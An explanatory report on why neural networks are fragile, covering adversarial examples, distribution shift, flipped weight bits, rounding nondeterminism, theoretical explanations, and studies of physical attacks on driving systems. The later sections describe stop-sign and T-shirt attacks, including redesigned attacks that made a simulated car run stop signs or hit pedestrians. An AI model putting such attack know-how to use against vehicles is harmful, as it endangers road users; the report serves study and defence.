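# How fragile neural networks lead to faulty recommendations and faulty autonomous actions

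## What it means for a network to be fragile

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and computes another list of numbers. Engineers run a training procedure that adjusts the weights over a large collection of examples until the outputs are close to the ones they want, so they do not write the rule that connects inputs to outputs themselves. Neural networks now label medical scans, rank products in online shops, steer cars, and write and run computer code.

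A network is fragile when a small or irrelevant change in its input, setting or hardware produces a large change in its output. For example, it may label a road sign differently in light fog than in clear air. Whether this causes harm depends on how the label is used. A wrong label can remain in a photo album for years without consequence, but in a car it may determine whether the brakes come on.

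### From scores to decisions

A neural network can be written as a function f of its input x. If the network classifies pictures of road signs, f(x) is a list of scores, one for each kind of sign. Designers have several ways of turning these scores into a decision.

The most common way to turn scores into a decision is to take the highest score. Suppose "stop" scores 0.48 and "speed limit" 0.46, with the rest spread over other signs. The decision is "stop", and the *margin*, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, is 0.02. A smudge on the lens that shifts just 0.011 from the first score to the second reverses the decision, and the rest of the system then receives "speed limit" instead of "stop".

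A small change in a network's score can also reverse a decision that depends on a threshold. If a screening program refers every patient who scores above 0.5, a patient at 0.501 is referred and a patient at 0.499 is not. A shop's search page sorts products by score, so a small change can swap two neighbours in the list, which matters most at the top, where customers look. In steering, however, the network's output is itself the command, an angle in degrees, so a slightly different output means a slightly different turn. Such a network is fragile only if a small change in its input can cause a large change in the angle.

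One can write the opposite of fragility as a formula. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on building software with machine learning, gives it as

∀x, x′: d(x, x′) < ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

Here f(x) stands for the final label, d measures how far apart two inputs are, and ε is the largest distance that still counts as small. In words: any two inputs closer together than ε must get the same label. (For a steering angle, one would ask instead that the two commands differ by less than some tolerance.)

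No useful network can meet this requirement for every input. One could turn a picture of a stop sign into a picture of a speed-limit sign through a long series of steps, each smaller than ε. If no step may change the label, both signs must get the same label. The chapter therefore treats robustness as a property of a particular input and its neighbourhood. Every network with a boundary between two labels still has non-robust inputs close to that boundary.

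Defining robustness also requires choosing d, or in the chapter's words, answering "Robust against what?" The number of pixels that change is a poor guide to whether the output should change. Rotating a photograph of a sign by a few degrees alters nearly every pixel but does not change the sign's meaning. A tumour may occupy only a few dozen pixels of a scan, yet a network that gave the same output with and without it would be worthless. Someone who knows the task has to decide which changes are irrelevant, and a claim that a network is robust is only as good as that judgement.

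### Where the change comes from

A *perturbation* is any change to an input or to operating conditions, whether accidental, natural or chosen by an attacker. This report separates five sources of fragility because engineers detect and treat them differently. The literature's usual division of robustness into adversarial and natural, which *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) also uses in discussing the European Union's AI Act, is too coarse for tracing faults.

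An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, to make a network get it wrong. The standard illustration is a stop sign with a few small stickers placed so that a sign-reading network labels it as a speed limit sign. Random stickers would rarely cause this error, but that doesn't protect the network from attackers, who search for placements that do.

Even without an attacker, natural variation can disturb an input that the network would otherwise handle well. Examples include rain on the camera, a tilted sign, an ageing sensor and heavy image compression. In ordinary safety work, these are the perturbations that matter most, because that work deals with what will happen by chance or from causes that engineers can anticipate.

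*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives the example of a network that is trained on clean, sunny-day images and is then given images taken in rain. The paper separates two forms of shift. In the first, familiar kinds of object appear in an unfamiliar style or place, such as a street that is wet. In the second, objects appear that belong to none of the network's categories, such as a type of vehicle that did not exist when engineers collected the training data.

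The distinction between natural variation and distribution shift is unclear, and papers draw it differently. *Lost in Vagueness* treats them as the same thing. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) allows that an attacker can also cause a shift. A workable rule is that natural variation affects a single input, such as one blurred frame, while a shift affects the whole stream of inputs, such as those from a winter of driving in a rainy city.

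Distribution shift is hard to guard against because nobody can say exactly what the training data covered. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, explains that camera images contain so many numbers that, pixel by pixel, every image lies far from every other, so "close to the training data" has no obvious meaning. It is also difficult to determine with existing methods whether a new input falls within what the training data covered.

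*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) bases its definition on this problem, calling a system brittle if it works well within some bounds and poorly outside them. Fragility, as defined above, is broader because it includes failures within those bounds. The stickered stop sign may lie well inside any bounds a designer would think to draw, and the same paper argues that good performance within the bounds is uncertain for deep networks.

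The change can also occur in the hardware, while the input stays the same. Computers store each weight as a row of bits, one of which holds the sign. If a cosmic ray flips that bit, a weight of 0.5 becomes −0.5, and every later calculation with that weight uses the wrong value. MLSysBook's *Robust AI*, another textbook chapter, calls such temporary disturbances transient faults and distinguishes them from permanent faults, such as a worn-out component, and intermittent faults, such as a loose connection.

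A hardware fault does not always cause damage. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on keeping language model training running through faults, lists three possible outcomes once a fault reaches the software: the output is still correct, the program crashes or hangs, or the data are wrong without warning. Engineers call the last outcome silent data corruption, which *LLM-PRISM* (2026) defines as incorrect results without a crash or any explicit signal of failure. When the hardware is sound, a network's errors are also usually silent, because the output for a misread sign has the same format as the output for a correctly read one.

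The last source is variation between runs: the same network can give different outputs even with the same weights and input. Some of this is deliberate, because chatbots often pick each next word partly at random. But outputs can vary even when the program always picks the highest-scoring word, and *LLM-42* (2026) traces this variation to rounding.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a calculator that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A company that runs a language model processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. If two candidate words are nearly tied, the rounding can determine which one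 the model produces, and all the later text builds on that word. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that someone who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get two different answers purely because of other people's unrelated requests at the time.

### Inaccuracy and wrong goals are different faults

A network can be accurate on average and still be fragile. For example, two networks that read road signs might each label 95 per cent of test photographs correctly. The first makes mistakes only on signs half hidden by trees, and its correct answers stay the same under blur, tilt and poor light. The second is fragile, because a slight blur makes a third of its correct answers wrong. A buyer choosing one for a car could not tell them apart by the test score alone.

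A program can also be robust but inaccurate. One that labels every picture "stop" satisfies the formula above but is useless, because robustness in the formal sense requires only that the answer stay the same, whether or not it is right.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) study software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by using other programs. They note that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They measure consistency (whether an agent behaves the same way when run again under identical conditions) and robustness (whether it still performs well when conditions change) separately from the success rate. The AI Act also lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate properties and requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate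 level of each (European Commission, *Article 15*).

Inaccuracy can be dangerous even when a network is perfectly stable. According to the National Academies, an error rate of 5 per cent is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while critical subsystems in safety engineering must have failure rates below one in a billion.

Pursuing the wrong goal is a different fault from fragility. Suppose a video service trains its ranking network to maximise viewing time, and the network promotes upsetting videos because people watch them to the end. No small change is needed to trigger this behaviour. The network is doing what training rewarded, and a more stable version would do the same harm more consistently.

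Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to put numbers on part of this distinction. They split a model's error into two terms:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. On a straight road, the right steering angle is zero. Suppose one network steers 5 degrees left on every run, and another steers 5 degrees left on half its runs and 5 degrees right on the rest. Both have an average squared error of 25, but the first network's error is all bias, while the second's is all variance because its average angle is zero. Hägele and colleagues compare failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents, and associate failures dominated by bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective.

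The split between bias and variance is useful, but it only partly matches fragility. A network that classifies the stickered stop sign as a speed limit sign on every run has no variance on that input. Its error counts as pure bias, even though it is a clear case of fragility and nobody gave the network a wrong goal. The measure captures variation between runs well, but a low value is little evidence that a network can handle adversarial examples or rain.

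### Advice, control and the chain to harm

A network's output can affect the world directly or through a recommendation. *Safety* contrasts a controller that accelerates a vehicle with medical software that suggests an unsafe radiation treatment to a physician. The medical software is a recommender, so a person or another program may reject what it proposes. A controller's output moves or alters something directly, and the result changes the controller's next input.

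A controller's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In modern systems the policy is often a network. Engineers test a network in *open loop* when they feed it recorded inputs one at a time and mark each output. In *closed loop*, the network's outputs change the inputs that follow. If a car steers slightly left, for example, its next camera image shows the road from slightly further left, and the policy acts on that image. It may steer back and correct a small mistake, or the mistake may grow.

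Whether a system is a recommender or a controller depends on how it is used, and the standard levels of driving automation show that the difference is one of degree. At Level 2, the car steers and accelerates, but the driver must stay engaged and ready to take over. At Level 4, the car needs no human intervention within a predefined area or set of conditions. A software agent has no motor, but it is still a controller because its actions change its later inputs. After it deletes a file, the next list of files it receives is shorter. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report, describes the practical concern that agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does damage. Recommenders can also create a feedback loop, though more slowly, when a shop retrains its ranking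 on purchases that the ranking encouraged.

In every one of these systems a fault has to travel along the same chain before it hurts anyone: input, output, decision, action, harm.

| System | Input | Output | Decision | Action | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Image of a stop sign | Score for each kind of sign | "Speed limit" | Car does not brake | Collision |
| Screening program | Scan | Score for disease | Below the threshold | Doctor sends the patient home | Treatment comes too late |
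| Online shop | Search words and product descriptions | Score for each product | Order of the list | Customer buys the top item | Money spent on a worse product |
| Software agent | Instruction and list of files | Scores for possible next words | Text of a delete command | Computer runs the command | Records lost for good |

A *component-level failure* is a wrong output from one network. A *system-level failure* is a wrong action by the whole machine or service. For cars, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) gives collisions and traffic violations as examples. Neither kind of failure implies the other. A car that misreads a sign in one frame but reads it correctly in the next thirty can still stop in time. Conversely, *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes errors that look harmless by the usual measures of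 perception but still cause system-level failures. Research has paid more attention to components than to systems. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found little work on why some attacks on a network don't cause the vehicle to fail.

Even a wrong action may hurt nobody. Safety engineers use the word *hazard* for a condition in which an accident can happen. A delivery robot that goes too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians is in a hazardous condition, but on an empty pavement it hits no one. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, which proposes common terms for governments, similarly distinguishes AI incidents, which lead to actual harm, from AI hazards, which are potentially harmful.

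### Kinds of harm

Physical injury is the obvious harm, and the one most familiar to traditional safety engineers. In medicine, a patient who needs care can be denied it because a score falls just below a threshold, while a healthy person who scores just above it can be sent for tests and treatment that use up money and a clinic's time. Financial loss may be trivial for each customer of a shop but large for a seller whose product drops off the first page.

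Some changes to data cannot be undone. An agent that sorts a table wrongly causes a nuisance, but one that erases the table may destroy the only copy. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score how often an agent breaks its constraints separately from how severe the violations are. They also leave the resulting safety score out of their overall average, because safe behaviour 99 per cent of the time could otherwise hide a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent.

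Machines that run the same network can also fail together. If each of a thousand human drivers independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misreading a certain sign on a given day, about one of them will misread it on a typical day. Now suppose a thousand cars run identical networks, and each day there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of some condition, perhaps an odd angle of low sun, that makes all of them misread the sign. The long-run average is still one misreading a day, but typically years would pass with none and then a thousand would happen at once, far more than roads or hospitals could absorb. A backup copy of the network in each car would help when a cosmic ray flips a bit, because the ray strikes only one chip, but it would not help with the low sun, because both copies would compute the same wrong label.

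## Why a small change in the input changes the output

A smudge on the lens reverses a decision only if it shifts the scores by more than the margin. The size of the shift depends on how steeply the scores respond to the pixels. If that response is shallow enough relative to the margin, no small change can flip the decision.

### The safety condition

The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) describes it loosely as a bound on the slope. If the constant is k and the input changes by ε, the output changes by at most kε.

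For a classifier, the function that matters is the difference between two scores, g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x), where c is the chosen label and j is a rival. The decision stays with c as long as g is positive, and g(x) is the margin over that rival. If L is the Lipschitz constant of g, then a change δ in the input can lower g by at most L times the size of δ, written ‖δ‖. The rival therefore cannot overtake while

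‖δ‖ < g(x) / L

With more than two possible labels, one computes this bound for each rival label and keeps the smallest. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) proves a tighter bound that needs L only in a neighbourhood of x. A good classifier's output changes little within each class and sharply at the borders between classes, so the borders make a constant that covers all inputs large, even when x is far from any of them. In the paper's experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

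A large margin alone is little evidence of robustness. Multiplying every score by ten also multiplies both the margin and L by ten, so the safe distance does not change. A network can therefore be both very confident and very fragile. A change smaller than the limit cannot flip the decision, but a larger one may or may not. For a classifier that only adds up weighted inputs, the limit is exact.

### A worked example

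A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels gives 10,000 inputs, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Suppose g is a weighted sum of these inputs, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the margin for this photograph is 1.

Someone who knows the weights can lower every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and raise every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change reduces g by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so ten thousand of them reduce it by 1. That is the whole margin, and any further reduction flips the decision. Each pixel has changed by only 1 per cent of the range from black to white, which a person would hardly notice.

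The safety condition gives the same figure. If the size of a change is the largest shift in any one pixel, L is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is 100, so the limit is 1/100 = 0.01.

If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01, each pixel still contributes 0.0001, but most of the contributions cancel. A sum of 10,000 random +1s and −1s is typically about √10,000 = 100 in size, so g moves by about 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth of the margin. To move g far enough to change the decision, random changes would have to move each pixel by about 1, the entire range from black to white.

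The ratio between the two effects, 100, is the square root of the number of inputs. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves that, up to a constant factor, a linear classifier with d inputs withstands random noise √d times larger than the smallest chosen change that flips its output. The paper also measures the gap on handwritten fours and fives from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images with 784 pixels each. With every image scaled to length 1, chosen changes of length 0.08 were enough, on average, to flip a linear classifier's output, while it withstood random changes of length 0.97. More flexible classifiers withstood larger changes of both kinds, but a similar gap remained.

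### Competing explanations

Deep networks often behave much like weighted sums when the input changes only slightly, although they are not weighted sums. The example also doesn't explain why training places the border between two labels so close to ordinary inputs.

A classifier can label its examples correctly without being sensitive to small changes in them. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant* shows that if examples with opposite labels lie at least c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c labels them all correctly and keeps those labels under any change smaller than c/2. By the paper's calculation, such a classifier could be provably robust for 95 per cent of samples. But the function is built around known examples. Training may not find it, and it may not work well on new pictures.

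Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, looked for the cause in the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. They trained a network to tell whether a point lay on the inner or outer of two spheres in 500 dimensions. After 50 million training points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million test points. But when they searched near typical points on the inner sphere, they found misclassified points on that same sphere at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart.

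The reason is that nearly all the surface of a sphere in many dimensions lies close to any equator one cares to draw. Suppose a network gets 1 per cent of the surface wrong. Even if all the errors sit in one cap around a pole, the cap has to stretch almost to the equator to cover 1 per cent, and so it comes close to most other points. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to the nearest error can be no more than about

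Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where p is the accuracy, n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. For 99 per cent accuracy in 500 dimensions this comes to about 0.1, whatever the design of the network. On this task, the only way to push the errors further away is to make fewer of them.

For real images, geometry cannot be the whole explanation. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1 per cent of the digits but lies 6.59 away from a digit on average. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. Geometry would therefore allow a network about five times as robust at roughly the same accuracy.

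*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that small input changes can alter a network's output because of features in the training data. A feature here is any quantity one can compute from an input, such as how furry the animal in a photograph looks. Some features predict the label well on ordinary photographs, but a tiny change to the pixels can make them indicate the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues call these non-robust features. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses them along with the rest.

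"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a main experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each training photograph very slightly so that an existing network gave it a wrong label, then recorded that label as correct. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with a dog under "cat", for example. The researchers then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels. When they picked the wrong labels at random, the new network scored 63.3 per cent, against 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent after normal training.

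In a stricter version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so all dogs were labelled as cats, for instance. A network that learned from what people can see would have called every dog a cat and scored close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7 per cent. The tiny alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples are mere noise. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can also have other causes.

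The most recent of the three explanations is that the cause lies in the network. *Trust but Verify* (2019) proposed that networks are fragile because they compress features. A network that classifies MNIST digits, for example, reduces 784 pixels to ten scores, so it must discard most of what distinguishes one image from another. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) expressed this idea mathematically in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted for 2026.

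An ideal classifier's score would change fastest along the straight path from a photograph of one breed of dog to the nearest photograph of another. A trained network's score may change fastest in a different direction, at an angle θ to that path. The score then changes along the path at only cos θ times its fastest rate, so an attacker who alters the image in the fastest direction can produce the same change in score over about cos θ times the distance. If cos θ is 0.1, a tenth of the distance is enough.

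For artificial data with d dimensions, Gao and colleagues proved that the best possible classifier withstands any change up to a size proportional to √d, while certain networks fail under changes whose size does not grow with d. The √d in the worked example comes from a different comparison. Fawzi and colleagues compared random and chosen changes on one classifier, whereas Gao and colleagues compared two classifiers under the worst change. Gao and colleagues point out that the gap between random and chosen changes exists even for the best classifier, so it cannot explain why networks in particular are so fragile.

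The paper's measurements fit the theory well on small artificial problems. With 12 inputs, the theory predicted that trained networks would have 0.33 of the best possible robustness on average, and the measured figure was 0.36. The evidence from real photographs is much more limited. On four pictures of springer spaniels, a change of 6 to 8 per cent of half the distance to the nearest Afghan hound picture was enough to change the label to "Afghan hound". The theory's predictions were close for two of the pictures and much too low for the other two. The title's "root cause" is a strong claim for this much evidence, and the paper lists more general data and network designs as future work.

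Gao and colleagues propose an alternative to Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of fragility. In a statement from the University of Iowa (2026), Lu calls fragility a mathematical consequence of compression, not just the result of non-robust features in the training data. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on supposedly robust features still failed under stronger attacks.

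*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) studies convolutional networks, long the standard kind for images, with random weights and no training. It proves that, for typical inputs, changing the input by one step of gradient descent flips the output with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The step is only about 1/√d of the size of the input, up to a constant factor, where d is the number of values in the input. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388. Because these networks were not trained on any data, features of the data cannot explain their fragility. The proof requires a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, which excludes the popular ReLU function. It also does not show how training changes the size of the step needed to flip the output.

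Most of these explanations can be true at once. The geometry of many dimensions explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up, and how errors can be rare yet close to every input. The other two accounts concern the direction in which the border is close. As Gao and colleagues suggest, a compressed feature may well be predictive in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. It could be a small part of the difference between dogs and cats that is still enough to classify ordinary photographs correctly. Similarly, Gilmer and colleagues calculated that on the 2,000-dimensional spheres, a model could ignore 62 per cent of its inputs and still make only about one error in 10¹⁴.

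Researchers disagree mainly about the remedy. Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from a training set, and ordinary training on the filtered set produced a much more robust network. Gao and colleagues argue against removing these features, because a robust classifier may need them as parts of larger ones. Neither side's evidence rules out the other's mechanism. The network alone doesn't easily explain the findings on mislabelled photographs, nor does the data alone easily explain fragility in networks trained without them.

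### Why random noise is a poor test

An engineer might test a network by adding random noise to its inputs and counting how often the label changes. The worked example shows why the results can mislead: random changes rarely line up with the weights. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, put a number on this. Suppose the border is flat and lies at distance ε from an input with n numbers, and someone draws random changes of length up to δ. The chance that one of them crosses the border is at most

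½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

Sutton and colleagues tested this on several image collections, including German traffic signs, for which they trained networks to tell two kinds of sign apart. For the median pair of signs, the network labelled 98.5 per cent of test images correctly, and an attack could flip the label on 77 per cent of the images. For each image whose label the attack flipped, they drew 2,000 random changes up to five times as large as the attack's change. In about 95 per cent of these images, none of the random changes flipped the label.

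At ten times the length, however, 36 per cent of the images flipped under at least one random change, whereas the formula predicts roughly one image in 800. This may be because real borders curve towards the input, or because the attacks missed even smaller changes that would have worked. Either way, noise reveals more about a small image than the formula implies. It reveals very little about larger photographs. At ten times the length, it flipped only 2.5 per cent of the vulnerable images for ResNet50, a widely used network, although attacks had succeeded on 94 per cent of all images.

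A good result under random noise is useful evidence of how a network will handle random noise, such as the grain of a camera sensor in the dark. It is weak evidence of how the network will handle an attacker, or changes such as fog or a brighter lamp, which shift many pixels in the same direction. The harm from such a shift depends on whether the network's weights align with it.

### Image classifiers in 2025 and 2026

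Image classifiers remain easy to fool with deliberately chosen changes. Earlier studies mostly assumed that an attacker alters a picture before a phone or website compresses the file, which is different from the feature compression described above. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (April 2026) found that the same nominal amount of change shifts the network's output further when the attack comes after compression or inside the compressed file. This held across different datasets, network designs and strengths of compression. The paper attributes the effect to a smaller region around each image in which the label stays the same.

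Making a network smaller can also make it less robust. Barsbey and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, found that the kinds of regular structure that let engineers shrink a network conflict with robustness. The weakness persisted under adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on attacked inputs.

Gao and colleagues repeat the claim that defences based on earlier explanations "all end up broken without exception". This cannot be true of guarantees like those Hein and Andriushchenko proved, because no attack can succeed within the distance that a valid proof covers. However, that distance may be very small.

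### Shortcut features

A classifier can be fragile even when nobody is attacking it. Fawzi and colleagues give a small example in which the task is to tell vertical lines from horizontal ones in images of 5 by 5 pixels, each containing one line. Every pixel in the vertical images is also 0.02 brighter than normal, and every pixel in the horizontal images is 0.02 darker. On the same scale, the line stands out from its background by 1. A linear classifier that adds up all the pixels therefore gets every image right without using the line's direction.

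Brightness here is a *shortcut feature*: it predicts the label in the available data, but nobody meant the network to learn it. If the same classifier receives images from a camera that makes everything darker by 0.03, it labels every vertical line "horizontal" and still labels the horizontal lines correctly, so its accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent. The smallest change an attacker could use to flip this classifier's label is also a uniform change in brightness, so an ordinary difference between cameras can have the same effect as an attack. For images of 2 by 2 pixels, Fawzi and colleagues also built a classifier that responds to the direction of the line. With a similarly faint difference in brightness, flipping its label took a change about seven times as large, enough to alter the line itself.

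A shortcut can also be easy to see. If engineers photographed all their stop signs in towns and all their speed-limit signs on country roads, a network could separate the two by the buildings in the background. It would pass any test on photographs from the same collection, then mistake a stop sign among fields for a speed-limit sign. Replacing a street with a field changes the pixels enormously, and the safety condition does not protect against this error because it covers only changes smaller than its limit, even when larger ones are irrelevant to the task. Distribution shift often removes a shortcut in this way while leaving the sign unchanged.

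### Flipped bits in stored weights

The safety condition also assumes that the function stays the same while the input changes, but a flipped bit in a stored weight changes the function. The damage depends on which bit flips. A weight is commonly stored as one sign bit, eight bits for the scale and 23 for the digits. If the weight is 0.5, flipping the last digit bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which is negligible. Flipping the first scale bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is large enough to outweigh everything else in the calculation.

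In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues measured what such faults do to two driving systems in a simulator. They tested Learning by Cheating, a research system that drives without human help, and OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that works with more than 250 car models. In each run they flipped two bits in a single weight, out of roughly 21 million weights in the first network and 6 million in the second. They chose two because error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit but can only detect two.

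Without faults, neither system had an accident. The research system crashed in 5.9 per cent of runs when the fault was in a randomly chosen weight, and in 14 per cent when Schmedding and colleagues chose from the 50 weights that mattered most to the network's accuracy. In one case of silent data corruption, the network produced five points for the car to follow through a left turn, one of them wrong. The car fitted a curve through all five, swung wide and hit a wall. Flipping three bits, an error the memory cannot detect, had similar effects.

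OpenPilot had accidents in only about 0.1 per cent of runs with random faults, though the car left its lane or followed another too closely in 2.6 per cent. Its safety checks handed control back to the driver in 21 per cent of runs. These figures are not accident rates for cars on the road, because they apply only once a fault has occurred, and in the experiment the fault lasted for the whole drive. They do show how much the rest of the vehicle matters, since the research system had no alerts or safety checks and crashed every time it dangerously left its lane.

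## When a wrong output becomes a wrong action

A misread sign, like a flipped bit, does not necessarily cause an accident. The parts of the car between the neural network and the brakes can prevent one, but only if the error ends early enough.

### From the camera to the brakes

A driverless car's camera typically takes about 20 pictures, or frames, a second. For each frame, a network called an object detector lists the objects it finds, with their labels and positions. A second program, the tracker, compares successive lists and keeps a record, or track, of every object that seems to persist. The planner uses these tracks to choose a path and a speed, and the controller turns the planned speed into brake pressure.

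Trackers commonly start a track once the detector has reported an object in several frames in a row, and delete it once the object has been missing for several frames in a row. Apollo, Baidu's driving software, starts a track after four frames with the object and deletes it after six without. At 20 frames a second, a false sign that lasts a tenth of a second therefore never gets a track, and a real sign that goes undetected for a quarter of a second keeps its track. But trackers can lose an object's history when its label keeps changing, as happened before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

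A car must detect a stop sign while it still has room to brake. A car travelling at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. With hard braking of 6 m/s², that is about 15 metres at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and about 20 metres at 35 mph. At 30 mph, the car can still stop if the tracker has a track of the sign when the car is 15 metres from the line, even if the detector missed the sign at 40 metres. If the track starts at 10 metres, the car crosses the line even if the detector makes no further mistakes. A hidden sign therefore causes a violation only if it stays hidden over the stretch of road just before the braking distance.

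### Published attacks in a simulated car

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 papers that dealt closely with failures of the whole vehicle.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* reports one of the most direct tests of such failures. The researchers took three published attacks that change the surface of a stop sign so that a detector no longer reports it, and printed the altered signs at full size. They filmed the signs from the driving lane at distances from 45 metres down to 4 and ran the films through four detectors to get a detection rate for each of nine distance ranges. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and deleted the sign from the detector's output as often as the detectors had missed it in the films. The car used a standard tracker, Apollo's planner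 and OpenPilot's speed control, and it made ten runs for each combination of attack, detector and speed.

The most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2 per cent of cases, and the average over the five attack-detector pairs was about 45 per cent. Yet none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The rates at each distance explain this. For example, one attack on the YOLO v3 detector hid the sign in about half of all cases, but the detector still found it in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres. At 30 mph, the tracker was therefore tracking the sign before the car reached its braking distance.

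The figure of 71.2 per cent also overstates the attack's effect, because most of the apparent success was due to the detector's short range. The figure is a plain average over the nine ranges, and the detector, the older YOLO v2, never found even an unaltered sign in the five ranges beyond 20 metres. By the same average, it missed the unaltered sign 66.4 per cent of the time. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

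The researchers then redesigned two of the attacks around the whole vehicle, to work best at the distances where a missing track would make the car brake too late. They report that this raised the violation rate, the share of runs in which the car crosses the stop line, by "around 70%". The increase is in percentage points, from 0% to an average of about 72%, and covers only the six combinations of detector and speed in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign.

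| Detector | Sign hidden, published attack | Sign hidden, redesigned attack | Violations at 25 mph | Violations at 30 mph | Violations at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% | not counted | not counted |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% | 100% | not counted |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% (after a further adjustment) | 80% | 100% |

Each violation rate comes from only ten runs, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the contrast with zero is clear. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 hid the sign in 62.3 per cent of cases, and the car ran the sign every time at 35 mph. The earlier attack had hidden the sign in 71.2 per cent of cases without causing any violations. Higher speeds made the redesigned attack more effective because a faster car must start braking further away, where the sign is smaller in the picture and easier to hide.

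The published attacks were harmful under some conditions. At 35 mph, with YOLO v5, the researchers also tried gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², which takes about 36 metres instead of 20. The published attack then caused violations in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings, and in 50 per cent with those of Autoware, another driving program, which deletes a track after five missed frames. Pedestrians were also at greater risk than the stop-sign results suggest. A published attack that uses a printed T-shirt to hide its wearer from the detector led to collisions in about 47 per cent of simulated runs, and a redesigned version did so in about 82 per cent.

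### Tests on four commercial cars

The simulated car ran software that anyone can inspect, but car makers keep theirs secret. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried the same three published attacks on four recent car models from best-selling brands in the United States. They could not see the cars' networks, so they prepared the attacks using two public detectors and hoped they would also work on the cars. On the roof of a parking structure, they drove the cars past altered stop and speed-limit signs, and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver. They did not test whether the cars braked.

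Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave the researchers five functions to attack. With three attacks and two public detectors, there were 30 combinations, and the researchers tried each one three times. The attack worked every time in two combinations, both involving the stop-sign function of the same car, and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with the average of 51.6 per cent that the original papers had reported for attacks transferred to unfamiliar networks.

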